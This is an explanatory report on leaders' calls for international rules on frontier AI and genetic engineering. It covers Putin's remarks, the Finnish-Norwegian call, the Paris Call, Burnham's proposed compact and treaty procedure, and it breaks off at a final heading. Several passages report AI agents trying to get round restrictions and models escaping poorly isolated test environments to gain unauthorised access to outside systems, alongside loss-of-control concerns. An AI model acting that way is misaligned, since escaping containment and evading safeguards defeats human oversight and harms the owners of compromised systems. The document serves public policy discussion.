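# National leaders' calls for international rules on AI and genetic engineering

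## What leaders want to control, and what an international agreement is

In February 2024 Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, told the American interviewer Tucker Carlson that states would reach an international agreement on artificial intelligence and genetics once they saw a threat in the uncontrolled development of either, according to the Kremlin transcript that American Rhetoric republished. Other presidents, several prime ministers and a pope have also asked for international rules on one or both technologies. They don't all fear the same thing, and their requests range from a page of shared principles to a treaty with inspectors.

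### What "uncontrolled" means for AI

Most of the recent proposals concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software and answering medical questions, whereas older systems did one. Newer models will soon be more capable than this year's, so anyone who drafts a treaty has to decide whether a rule should apply to a fixed level of capability or to whichever models are the most capable at the time.

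The most dramatic fear is loss of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes this as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The UN General Assembly set up the panel of 40 experts in 2025 to assess AI. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs it, names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (roughly, one the developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let the system do so. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable, which seems right. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement, would make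 matters worse because people would have less time to examine each system before the next one arrived.

Misuse differs from loss of control because the system does what its user wants, and the danger comes from the user. More than 100 independent experts guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), lists the malicious uses they considered: crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Loss of control is in a separate group with other malfunctions. A government trying to prevent loss of control would want tests before release and a dependable way to shut a system down. Even a perfect off switch might not help against misuse, so the government would also want to know who has access to the system.

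AI can also be "uncontrolled" because its overseers can't keep up with it, even if there is no rogue system or criminal involved. Bengio said in July 2026 that AI capabilities are outrunning both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

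Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. This raises another worry, that a commander can deliberately hand over those decisions rather than lose control by accident.

### What it means for genetics

Doctors can already edit genes in a patient's body cells, such as the blood-forming cells of someone with sickle-cell disease, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable genome editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child carries the change in their reproductive cells and can pass it on. Putin's example of a person engineered to be an athlete, a scientist or a soldier would probably require heritable editing.

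Reproductive cloning means creating a child who is a genetic copy of a living or dead person. It does not require gene editing. The standard method in animals is to put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. The usual objections are that the procedure endangers the child and that people should not manufacture copies of one another.

An engineered pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other disease agent that someone has altered, for example to make it spread more easily or resist treatment. Engineered pathogens are the closest link between genetics and the AI debate, because one feared misuse of AI is helping people make them.

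These dangers give states different reasons to want an agreement. A country that bans cloning at home gets most of what it wanted, although its citizens may travel to a clinic abroad. But banning dangerous work on pathogens at home does not protect a country from an accident in a foreign laboratory. Frontier AI looks more like the pathogen case, at least if the fears about it are correct.

### From a leader's call to a treaty in force

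A leader's call for rules is the easiest step toward an international agreement, and it doesn't change the law. Alexander Stubb, President of the Republic of Finland, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway. Its signers want UN member states to explore an institution that would, among other things, convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability at which special duties or consultations would begin. They did not specify that level. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains that the text creates no UN agency or compulsory testing regime, and that governments would have to negotiate the details.

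They need a forum for that. Nearly every state belongs to the UN, which gives its agreements weight but also lets many governments object. Støre would like the G7 and the G20, two smaller groups of large economies, to take up the subject because they are more focused, according to the Romanian outlet DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Once states have a forum, they agree on a negotiating mandate, which sets what the negotiators may discuss and often a deadline. A narrow mandate can rule out a proposal before drafting begins.

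The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the basic rules for making other treaties, is a fair example of how long treaties take. The General Assembly convened the conference through resolutions of December 1966 and December 1967. Delegates met in Vienna for two months in 1968 and six weeks in 1969, adopted the text on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day. The convention entered into force on 27 January 1980.

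South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines adoption as the formal act by which negotiators settle the form and content of a treaty. No state has accepted any duty at that point. Signature comes next, and people tend to overestimate its legal effect. Most large treaties provide for signature subject to ratification, and the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that a state that signs on those terms takes on no positive obligations. Until it ratifies or makes clear that it won't, however, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

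Ratification is the step, after signature, by which a state accepts a treaty as binding law. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass any legislation it needs. Even after parliament approves, the government must deposit a signed document with the treaty's depositary, or custodian. There is generally no deadline, so a treaty signed by one president can remain unratified under several successors. States that missed the signing can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect. A state can also attach reservations, statements that exclude or modify how particular provisions apply to it, unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its purpose.

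A treaty's negotiators decide what must happen before it binds anyone. A 1967 protocol on refugees needed six accessions, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications or their equivalent. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by every state on a list, so any one of those states can keep it from taking effect. The United States had still not ratified it when McNamara (2024) reviewed the condition of arms control in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*.

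Once a treaty enters into force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. The treaty does not bind other states without their consent. This is a serious limit for AI, because the United States holds 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China holds 15 per cent, according to estimates reported by dpa-AFX. A treaty that neither country joined would cover at most a tenth of that computing power.

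Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. Methods range from reports that governments write about themselves to more intrusive checks such as inspections. No world police force enforces treaties, but if a check turns up a breach, the other parties can turn to consultation, conciliation, arbitration or the International Court of Justice, depending on what the treaty provides. They may also have grounds to suspend the treaty or end it. Some treaties set up a special procedure for handling breaches, though not always at once. The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, for example, adopted their detailed non-compliance procedure only in 1992.

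Agreeing on international rules takes a long time. According to the Valdai Club's *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?* (2019), states needed almost a quarter of a century to devise global rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and a control regime for missile technology came almost 50 years after the first long-range rockets. The essay's point that regulators have always lagged and still managed to regulate is partly reassuring, but less so if new AI models arrive every few months.

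### What a single objector can do

Suppose forty states meet to draft a treaty that would require governments to report every large AI training run. They measure a run's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Thirty-nine states like the text. The fortieth, an invented country called Arvania, has huge data centres and would rather not share information about them.

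Under a consensus rule, a decision fails if any participating state objects. Arvania objects and there is no treaty. It didn't have to win the argument or find an ally. It may not even have to speak, because the others know what it can do and will probably weaken the text in advance to keep it quiet. (Consensus is not quite the same as a unanimous vote. A state that dislikes a text but stays silent lets it through.)

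Suppose the same forty states instead decide by a two-thirds vote, the default for an international conference under Article 9 of the United Nations convention on treaties. If everyone votes, 27 votes are enough, and the text passes by 39 to 1. Arvania can no longer block the treaty, but it doesn't sign, so the treaty doesn't bind it and it keeps running its data centres as before. How much the other thirty-nine gain depends on how much of the danger is in Arvania.

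This is why governments fight over procedure before substance. A conference can choose a different voting rule by the same two-thirds majority, and a text that states draw up outside a conference needs the consent of all of them by default. The treaty's terms can also give a state back its veto. If the thirty-nine make entry into force depend on Arvania's ratification, Arvania can keep the treaty they adopted from ever taking effect.

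### The forms an agreement can take

A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is legally binding. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* has separate entries for treaties, conventions, protocols, declarations and memoranda of understanding, but legally, any written agreement between states that is governed by international law is a treaty, whatever they call it. In practice, a convention or protocol is usually binding, which means it creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. A declaration or compact is usually a political text that leaders endorse but that creates no legal duties. A government that ignores such a text risks embarrassment and perhaps some lost trust.

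States can even do without a common text. McNamara revives a Cold War idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one power voluntarily takes a step to lower a risk and keeps pressing its rivals to match it. He thinks the European Union is the most likely AI power to start. The method is quick to use but equally quick for any participant to reverse.

A technical standard is narrower than a declaration and often more useful. It sets out in detail how to do something, such as how evaluators should test a model before release. Specialists usually write it, and companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.

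With a framework convention, states accept general duties now and leave the specific numbers for later protocols. They did this to protect the ozone layer, adopting a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. This approach lets governments commit themselves before they agree on everything, but the later protocol may never be adopted.

A prohibition treaty bans an act or an object, as the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines does. It works best when everyone can recognise what is forbidden. Cloning a child meets that condition fairly easily, but frontier AI does not, since the same model may help both a chemist and a poisoner. McNamara sees some merit in a treaty modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which stigmatises states that step outside it. But he doubts that stigma would be enough, because others can easily copy many AI technologies once someone has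 paid to invent them. He suggests backing the treaty with licences for developers and tracking of the chips used to train models, much as governments track weapons-grade uranium.

An international agency has permanent staff who can set standards, inspect or call meetings. Stubb prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, DCNews reported, although he wants to keep other options open. Creating an agency with real powers would normally require a treaty, so this route would still involve slow ratification.

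Most of these models come from weapons control. The Valdai Club essay gives three purposes for past weapons rules: limiting human suffering, keeping certain actors away from certain technologies, and preventing all-out nuclear war. None of these neatly covers an AI system that escapes its developer's control or a parent who wants an edited embryo. These forms of agreement may still work for such cases, but the cases resemble missile control less than the leaders' comparisons suggest.

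### Who counts as a national leader

A national leader is a head of state or head of government, including the pope as head of Vatican City State. These leaders can commit their countries. They and foreign ministers may sign a treaty without showing written proof of their authority, while almost anyone else needs a document called full powers.

The September 2026 call had 22 signers when Finland published it. Eighteen were national leaders, from 17 countries, since both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The others were the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. DCNews incorrectly described the signers as 22 states.

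António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the call and urged member states to act on it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). As depositary of more than 550 treaties, he must act impartially towards the governments that join them. He also cannot commit a state to an agreement, so his appeals are context for what national leaders do.

The heads of AI companies can't sign a treaty for a state either, but they may matter more than most of the people who can. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. Governments build and guard nuclear weapons themselves, but private firms build frontier AI, and a treaty would apply to those firms mainly through national law. The first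 demand in the Finnish president's text is for companies to adopt "mandatory" testing before they release a model, but only a government can make a test mandatory.

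## Putin's position: states will negotiate when they feel threatened

Carlson asked Putin when the "AI empire" would begin, but Putin turned to genetics and to reports that Elon Musk had put a chip in a person's brain. According to the transcript on American Rhetoric, he said that Musk could not be stopped, so someone had to find common ground with him and bring the work under rules. He then said much the same about states, in a short passage that is still the clearest statement of his view.

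### The argument in order

Putin starts from the claim that nobody can stop the research. He compared AI and genetics to gunpowder, whose use no one managed to stop either. He gave Carlson no reason for this, but his later remarks suggest one. He made them in November 2024 at the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum he addresses every year. According to a Japanese translation, E-wave Tokyo's *プーチン、ヴァルダイ国際討論クラブ・メンバーと討論* (2024), he called AI a priority for an economy with 2.4 per cent unemployment and a serious shortage of workers. He also likened it to nuclear technology, which is used in medicine, farming and transport as well as in weapons. A government that gave up something so useful would lose the benefits and still face whatever its rivals built.

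Putin says the nuclear powers came to terms out of fear, because they realised that careless use of their weapons could wipe out humanity. This is a strong argument because it assumes little about governments. They can remain enemies, as Washington and Moscow did, without trusting one another or sharing any values. They only have to want to survive and see that they can't do it alone. Putin expects people to reach the same realisation about AI and genetics, and negotiations to follow.

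How much Putin expects from those negotiations depends on the translation. In the Kremlin's English version, the time will come "to reach an international agreement". BreakingNews.ie's *Tucker Carlson's Putin interview* is more cautious: there will come "a period to negotiate", and Putin adds that this is only how it seems to him. The difference matters because negotiations can last for decades without producing an agreement, and the cautious version is easier to believe. Whether fear also leads governments to reach an agreement has to be judged from the historical record.

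Putin's claim that a technology can't be stopped is consistent with his prediction of rules for it, provided the rules govern its use. Nuclear treaties have limited tests, missiles and warheads without trying to stop research in physics. But rules limited to use work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. If the danger is loss of control, it could arise while a company is still training or testing a model, and an agreement that left research alone would come too late. Some dangers of genetic engineering are similar, since a pathogen can escape from the laboratory that made it.

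### From Sochi in 2017 to Valdai in 2026

Putin warned about genetic engineering before he warned about AI. At a youth festival in Sochi in October 2017, he said that a soldier whom scientists had designed to fight without fear or pain might be worse than a nuclear bomb.

In November 2023, at the annual AI conference of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, Putin said he would like states to agree before the danger arrived. The wish is sensible but hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because if states negotiate when they feel threatened, they have little reason to negotiate earlier. He did not repeat the wish in his answer to Carlson three months later, in which agreement follows the threat.

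Anyone who wants an early agreement on these terms has to make people feel the danger early. Putin tried something like that at Valdai on 1 October 2026. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's transcript, *Полная стенограмма речи Владимира Путина на форуме «Валдай» 1 октября 2026 года* (2026), he began by naming three ways technology could now cause general destruction: war, rapid environmental damage, and loss of control over technological processes that people had already started. He also said that the changes under way extended to the biological and moral nature of human beings.

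Later in the session, Putin addressed the debate over whether to slow research deliberately so that technology does not escape human control. As in his gunpowder remark, he said history shows that nobody can stop technical progress, but that people must understand its consequences, above all in war, according to 5-tv.ru's *Путин*. He added that AI had already made some decisions on its own, based on what it considered expedient.

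Putin then told the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five ballistic missiles. Petrov correctly suspected a fault and did not start the procedure for a retaliatory strike. Putin said that any algorithm would have treated the signal as clear grounds for striking back while the missiles were still in flight. He called the limits on AI in security a question of humanity's survival, according to the online newspaper Vzglyad's *Путин рассказал, как советский ракетчик предотвратил начало ядерной войны в 1983 году* (2026).

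The story strongly supports the narrow rule that people should keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It is weaker support for a claim about every possible algorithm. Petrov later explained that he had doubted the alarm partly because a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles, and a programmer could have built that reasoning into software. Somebody would have had to think of it beforehand, which is a fair point in Putin's favour. The story also concerns a danger that governments can avoid by not handing a decision to a machine. It is less relevant to a system that makes decisions nobody gave it, which Putin had just been describing.

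The Russian state broadcaster's report on the story, Vesti's *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова*, adds that the Russian army actively uses AI-equipped weapons in Ukraine. Its one example, from a mine-clearance project, is drones that can recognise munitions.

At Valdai, Putin called for an unprejudiced, professional international discussion of how armed forces now fight and how to keep that fighting within humanitarian limits. Life.ru's *«Последнее слово — за человеком»* reports that he also said it would be very good to work out rules for the use of AI in general, in good time and in the interests of all humanity, a wish he had expressed in 2023. He also said that a person must make the final decision and that AI should serve as a tool, though he qualified the second point with "at least as of today".

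Eight weeks later, on 26 November 2026, he returned to the Sberbank conference and spoke about AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Vzglyad (2026) quotes him as saying that agents do not ask permission for each step and can act outside human attention and control. The agents of citizens, companies and public bodies were already starting to make contracts and payments with one another. The state news agency TASS reports in *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined* that he wanted a clear list of the steps agents may not take without human oversight, and that he warned they were becoming "increasingly intelligent and cunning" and were trying to get round restrictions.

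Putin's call to limit what AI agents can do on their own was probably about rules for Russia, not international ones. Life.ru's *Путин призвал установить ограничения на самостоятельные действия ИИ-агентов* presents the limits as domestic and mentions the earlier Valdai proposal separately.

At the same conference, Putin said that incidents involving AI had multiplied around the world, and that specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks that used it. By his theory, a growing sense of threat should push states toward talks. But the remedies in Interfax's *Президент России призвал избежать лишних запретов и блокировок* (2026) were all national: protecting Russia's infrastructure, citizens and businesses, adjusting its laws, and avoiding excessive bans or attempts to block the technology. One bad month of cyberattacks may not be the kind of danger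 Putin had in mind when he talked to Carlson. Even so, his reaction points to a gap in his argument, because a government that feels threatened can focus on its own defences and postpone negotiations.

### Getting ahead

In January 2026 Putin said that Russia must be ahead in genetics because it might matter more for security than the atomic bomb. He had made almost the same comparison in Sochi, but there he was warning about what scientists might create.

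His statements on AI are consistent with this. At Valdai in 2024 he said that AI was "impossible to ban" and that Russia had to develop its own "sovereign" AI. The education ministry rushed both remarks into a patriotic lesson for pupils in grades 8 to 11, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024). At the Sberbank conference in November 2025 he said that leading states as well as companies were competing to have their own models, and called Russian development a matter of sovereignty over the state, technology and values. Vedomosti's *Владимир Путин предложил сформировать национальный план внедрения ИИ* (2025) gives the official target for AI's contribution to the economy as more than 11 trillion roubles by 2030. Putin also said that parts of government and the security services must rely entirely on Russian systems, and he warned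 against copying countries where detailed regulation had slowed new products, according to TASS's *Путин*.

Even at the Valdai session of October 2026, which included the story about Petrov, Putin expressed the ambition to lead. Regnum's *«Отложить в сторону дрязги»* reports him saying that a state can't be truly great unless it keeps pace with the times and ideally gets ahead of them.

Whether all this is consistent with wanting an agreement depends partly on which danger Putin means. In 2025 he worried that AI models could shape how people see the world. In 2026 he warned of a "digital totalitarianism" in which algorithms tuned by others would make everyone alike, according to 5-tv.ru's *Путин* (2026). If the danger is foreign influence, a country can address it directly by building its own models, and a treaty adds little. Having its own models also does not stop Russia from agreeing that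 people should control nuclear launches.

A state's aims conflict when it wants to lead in the same thing it says it wants to limit. It can't easily race to produce an engineered soldier while negotiating a ban on engineered soldiers. Being "ahead" in genetics could instead mean having better medicine, or defences against what others might make, and a state can pursue those while seeking limits. But a rival can't see its intentions, and research on defending against a pathogen can look a lot like research on making one.

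The best reply on Putin's behalf is that states often bargain from strength. A government that hasn't built a technology has no program to give up, and its rivals won't make concessions in return for restraint it already shows. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on missiles that both had in large numbers. On this view, Russia has to build first to give others a reason to negotiate, so pursuing a lead is a step toward an agreement.

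This is a reasonable account of how one state might behave, but agreement is difficult when both sides follow it. Suppose two states each refuse to sign anything while they are behind, and their capabilities can be measured on a single scale. Both will be willing to sign only when they are exactly equal, which will hardly ever happen in a fast-moving field. If each will instead sign as long as it has at least 80 per cent of the other's capability, they can agree whenever the ratio between them is from 0.8 to 1.25. Bargaining from strength can therefore lead to an agreement if strength means being close enough, but it mostly leads to more racing if strength means being ahead, which is what Putin asked for in January.

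Russia is not close to the leaders in frontier AI. The United States and China hold an estimated nine tenths of leading AI supercomputer power, and Russia shares the rest with every other country. In November 2026 Putin acknowledged that shortages of electricity, grid capacity and complex components were limiting the technological race. A country that is behind has a good reason to want rules that hold the leaders back, and the leaders have an equally good reason to be suspicious when it asks for them. Putin's position would look different if the gap closed. He expects smaller, cheaper models to do much of the work before long, on local servers and even phones, and he says that simple models are already learning tasks that only the most advanced could do before. That would help Russia catch up, but it would also make any agreement harder to enforce, because people could break it in many more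 places.

### Talks about what, and where?

Putin has proposed talks on the use of AI in war and security, with one principle, that a person should make the final decision. He has not offered a draft text, chosen a forum or suggested a method of verification. He has been even vaguer about genetics. He told Carlson that states would agree on how to regulate "these things", which could mean heritable genome editing, cloning, engineered pathogens or all of them, and each would need a different treaty.

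The lack of a forum is a significant obstacle to talks on AI. The United Nations is the obvious candidate, but Putin complained at Valdai in 2026 that Western countries have disproportionate influence there. Vedomosti's *Главные заявления Путина о выживании, цифровом тоталитаризме и правилах войны* (2026) reports that he supports reforming the UN but said this needs a consensus that is now hard to reach. If talks on AI have to wait for that reform, they will be delayed for a long time. Putin did not say that they must wait, but he did not name another forum.

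It is odder that he left out verification. In the same speech, he blamed the fall of the Soviet Union partly on its leaders' blind trust in the West and their belief in "gentlemen's agreements". Someone who drew that lesson should insist on inspections, or at least on a detailed written text with some way to catch cheats. His one principle makes verification harder, since an outsider who watches a drone attack can't easily tell whether a person approved it.

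After Putin spoke about weapons of mass destruction at Valdai in October 2014, Carnegie Endowment's *Putin's Valdai Gambit* (2014) considered whether his remarks were a tactical move to offset his harsh criticism of the United States or an invitation to serious discussion with Washington. The same doubt applies to his AI proposals, and their details may never have mattered to him. Other governments could easily test whether he is serious by asking Moscow for a draft. In the meantime, Russia's conduct in the long-running talks on autonomous weapons is better evidence of what it would accept than anything Putin says at Valdai.

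## Leaders who want common controls on frontier AI now

Putin expects states to negotiate when they feel threatened. Stubb, Støre, the British prime minister Andy Burnham and others think governments already have enough reason to feel threatened. These leaders haven't drafted a treaty either, but between September and early December 2026 they became much more specific than Putin about what an agreement might contain, such as who should test a model and who should be told when something goes wrong.

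### The case for acting now

Their argument starts with how fast AI is improving. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks (hacking and related work) that AI can finish on its own. The institute first found that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The strongest models released since then are improving faster still. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five. At the faster rate, a government that spends a year agreeing on a rule for models that can do a day's work will apply it to models that can do a week's. The figures cover only one kind of skill, and growth this fast may slow, but it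 would be rash to plan on that.

Fast progress is more alarming because safety methods are not keeping up. The institute wrote to Burnham in November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

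The leaders also point to past incidents. The September call cites AI systems that got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes some of these incidents, in which models got out of poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems. In late November a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools. Britain's cyber security centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

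The British evidence is weaker than it sounds. Nobody has established who attacked the department, and organisations may be reporting more AI-assisted attacks partly because they have started looking for them. Most of these leaders fear losing control of AI, and criminals who use it as a tool have not lost control of it. The models that got out of their test environments are much better evidence for that fear.

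Støre compared AI companies with arms makers to argue that governments have a duty to act. He told the Norwegian news agency NTB that if three heads of military companies had said they were losing control of what they produced, the government would have stepped in. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) places the remark a week after Evan Hubinger, a researcher and team leader at Anthropic, publicly warned about the pace of AI development. Norway can step into a Norwegian arms factory, but Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so Støre had to start phoning other governments.

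News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) notes that Norwegian researchers disagree about AI's risks and pace. A company that calls its own product dangerously powerful may also be advertising it. That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't fit some of the evidence well. On 30 November Anthropic said it was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Even a short delay like this costs money, unlike a warning on social media.

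### What Stubb and Støre asked for

Stubb and Støre launched their call on 21 September 2026, with three requests to different groups. It asks companies to write transparent safety protocols, test models before releasing them and let independent evaluators assess the risks. The signers want these evaluators to have "sufficient access", which may be the most important phrase in the text. An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product sees roughly what a customer sees. Evaluators could look for abilities that the usual filters hide if they had access to a version without those filters, or to records of how the company trained the model.

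Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, so that countries where people use the same model learn of failures elsewhere. They should also make sure that every region has scientific expertise and evaluation it can trust. Otherwise, a signatory like Moldova or Kenya would have to rely on what a foreign company or government tells it.

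The signers ask UN members to build on existing international mechanisms and to "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. Standards would define what developers should test, verification would show whether they did it, and meetings would let governments respond to alarming results. It is hard, though, for an outsider to verify anything about a model on a company's own computers.

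The thresholds are the most original part of the proposal and the least developed. Suppose states agreed to meet whenever a model could do, unaided, what would take a professional hacker a month, and a company then found that its unreleased model could do this. Someone would have to make the company report the result, and someone else would have to confirm it. The signers don't say whether the company could keep training the model before the ministers met, whether the ministers could order it to do anything, or what would happen if its home government didn't attend. They also don't say what counts as sufficient access or a serious incident. They probably left these questions open on purpose, since any answer would have lost them signatures.

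The signers ask for less than some readers have assumed. The cash.ch article *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that they want a worldwide body that sets binding standards and carries out checks. The word "binding" does not appear in the published text, and a body that "enables" verification might only help governments do the checking themselves. A political statement can't bind anyone, and the signers did not ask for a treaty that would.

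### Who signed

Reports differ on whether France signed. The office of the President of the Republic of Finland published the list of names on 21 September, and France is not on it. Nor are Britain, China and the United States. The 22 signers, with the offices they then held, were:

| Region | Signers |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Prime ministers Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Petteri Orpo (Finland), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland) and Kristen Michal (Estonia); presidents Alexander Stubb (Finland) and Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia) |
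| Rest of Europe | Chancellor Friedrich Merz (Germany); prime ministers Micheál Martin (Ireland), Rob Jetten (Netherlands) and Pedro Sánchez (Spain); President Maia Sandu (Moldova); Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission) |
| Africa | Presidents William Ruto (Kenya) and Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
| Asia, Türkiye and the Gulf | President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan); Prime Minister Lawrence Wong (Singapore); foreign ministers Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain) and Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates) |
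| North America and Oceania | Prime ministers Mark Carney (Canada) and Anthony Albanese (Australia) |

The call remained open to leaders of other countries, so more may have signed since. Both countries whose companies lead frontier AI are missing from the list, which is an important gap. The signers come from several continents and very different political systems, which makes it harder to dismiss the call as a European project.

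### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France held his own meeting on 9 November, bringing together about 50 leaders, researchers and company heads in Paris and by video. It produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed. All of these states except France already had a signer on the September call, so the meeting did very little to recruit governments.

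Ten AI developers signed the declaration, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They agreed to disclose what frontier models can do and where they fail, permit some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the American and Chinese governments. The declaration's case for cooperation is that "no actor, be it a state, a company, or an international organization," can manage all the risks alone. BetaKit adds that it isn't yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

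Macron went further in a post quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), saying he had secured commitments "from everyone" on independent and public risk assessment, on sharing alerts about serious incidents, and on making developers accountable. But Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone among the countries whose leaders took part, and none of the three signed. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined the talks. His presence is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes the United States will join the effort, though it doesn't commit the American government to anything.

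### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. In a September speech, he first promised to make AI the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and presented Britain as an honest broker. His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he said the G20 had formed small working groups to agree on principles that each country would carry out at home, and that this had worked.

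The method suits a group that has no power to make law. After 2008, international committees wrote standards for banks, and governments put many of them into national law without a new treaty. G20 leaders held their first crisis summit in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when all of them wanted to save the same financial system. Burnham, by contrast, is asking competing governments for restraint before a comparable disaster.

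Burnham set out the plan in detail on 30 November, before a committee of senior MPs. He began with the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated the day before, which the government published that afternoon. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, posted by the MP Byrne (2026), he read out a passage saying that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. The institute calls it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. It also believes, though it is again "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

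To his credit, Burnham read the qualification aloud, but his own language was stronger. In a press release, his office described the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point", and WSOC-TV quotes him telling the committee, "We're at the tipping point". The institute's letter gives good reason to prepare for recursive self-improvement, but it does not show that the tipping point has arrived. A government that opposes the compact will quickly notice the difference.

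The compact would rest on four "guardrails", as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets them out:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

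The guardrails on openness and independent checks are ordinary duties that a government could write into law now. The first guardrail describes a result, and according to the institute, nobody has reliable evidence that present techniques will achieve it in much more capable systems. If G20 leaders took it literally, they would have to say what a developer should do when it can't show that a model is controllable. Burnham's principle that humans must "always retain control" suggests that the developer should not build the model, but the four guardrails don't include that requirement. The fourth combines a hope about benefits with a rule against misuse, and an inspector could check only the rule.

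The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain will then work on the compact during its presidency year, aiming for agreement when leaders meet in Manchester. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates of that meeting as 27 and 28 November 2027. In the meantime, Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to the companies. The offer has some value because the institute's yearly budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart gets.

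Burnham acknowledged that the world can't wait until November 2027 to act, The Straits Times reports. His timetable leaves almost exactly a year between the warning and the summit. In that time, the length of cyber tasks that AI can do alone could increase fivefold, if the institute's five-month figure holds. The early standards are the best answer to this problem. Companies and governments could start using them in early 2027 whether or not the leaders sign anything, and leaders at the summit would find it easier to endorse standards already in use than to invent new ones.

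### Popes, former leaders and a king

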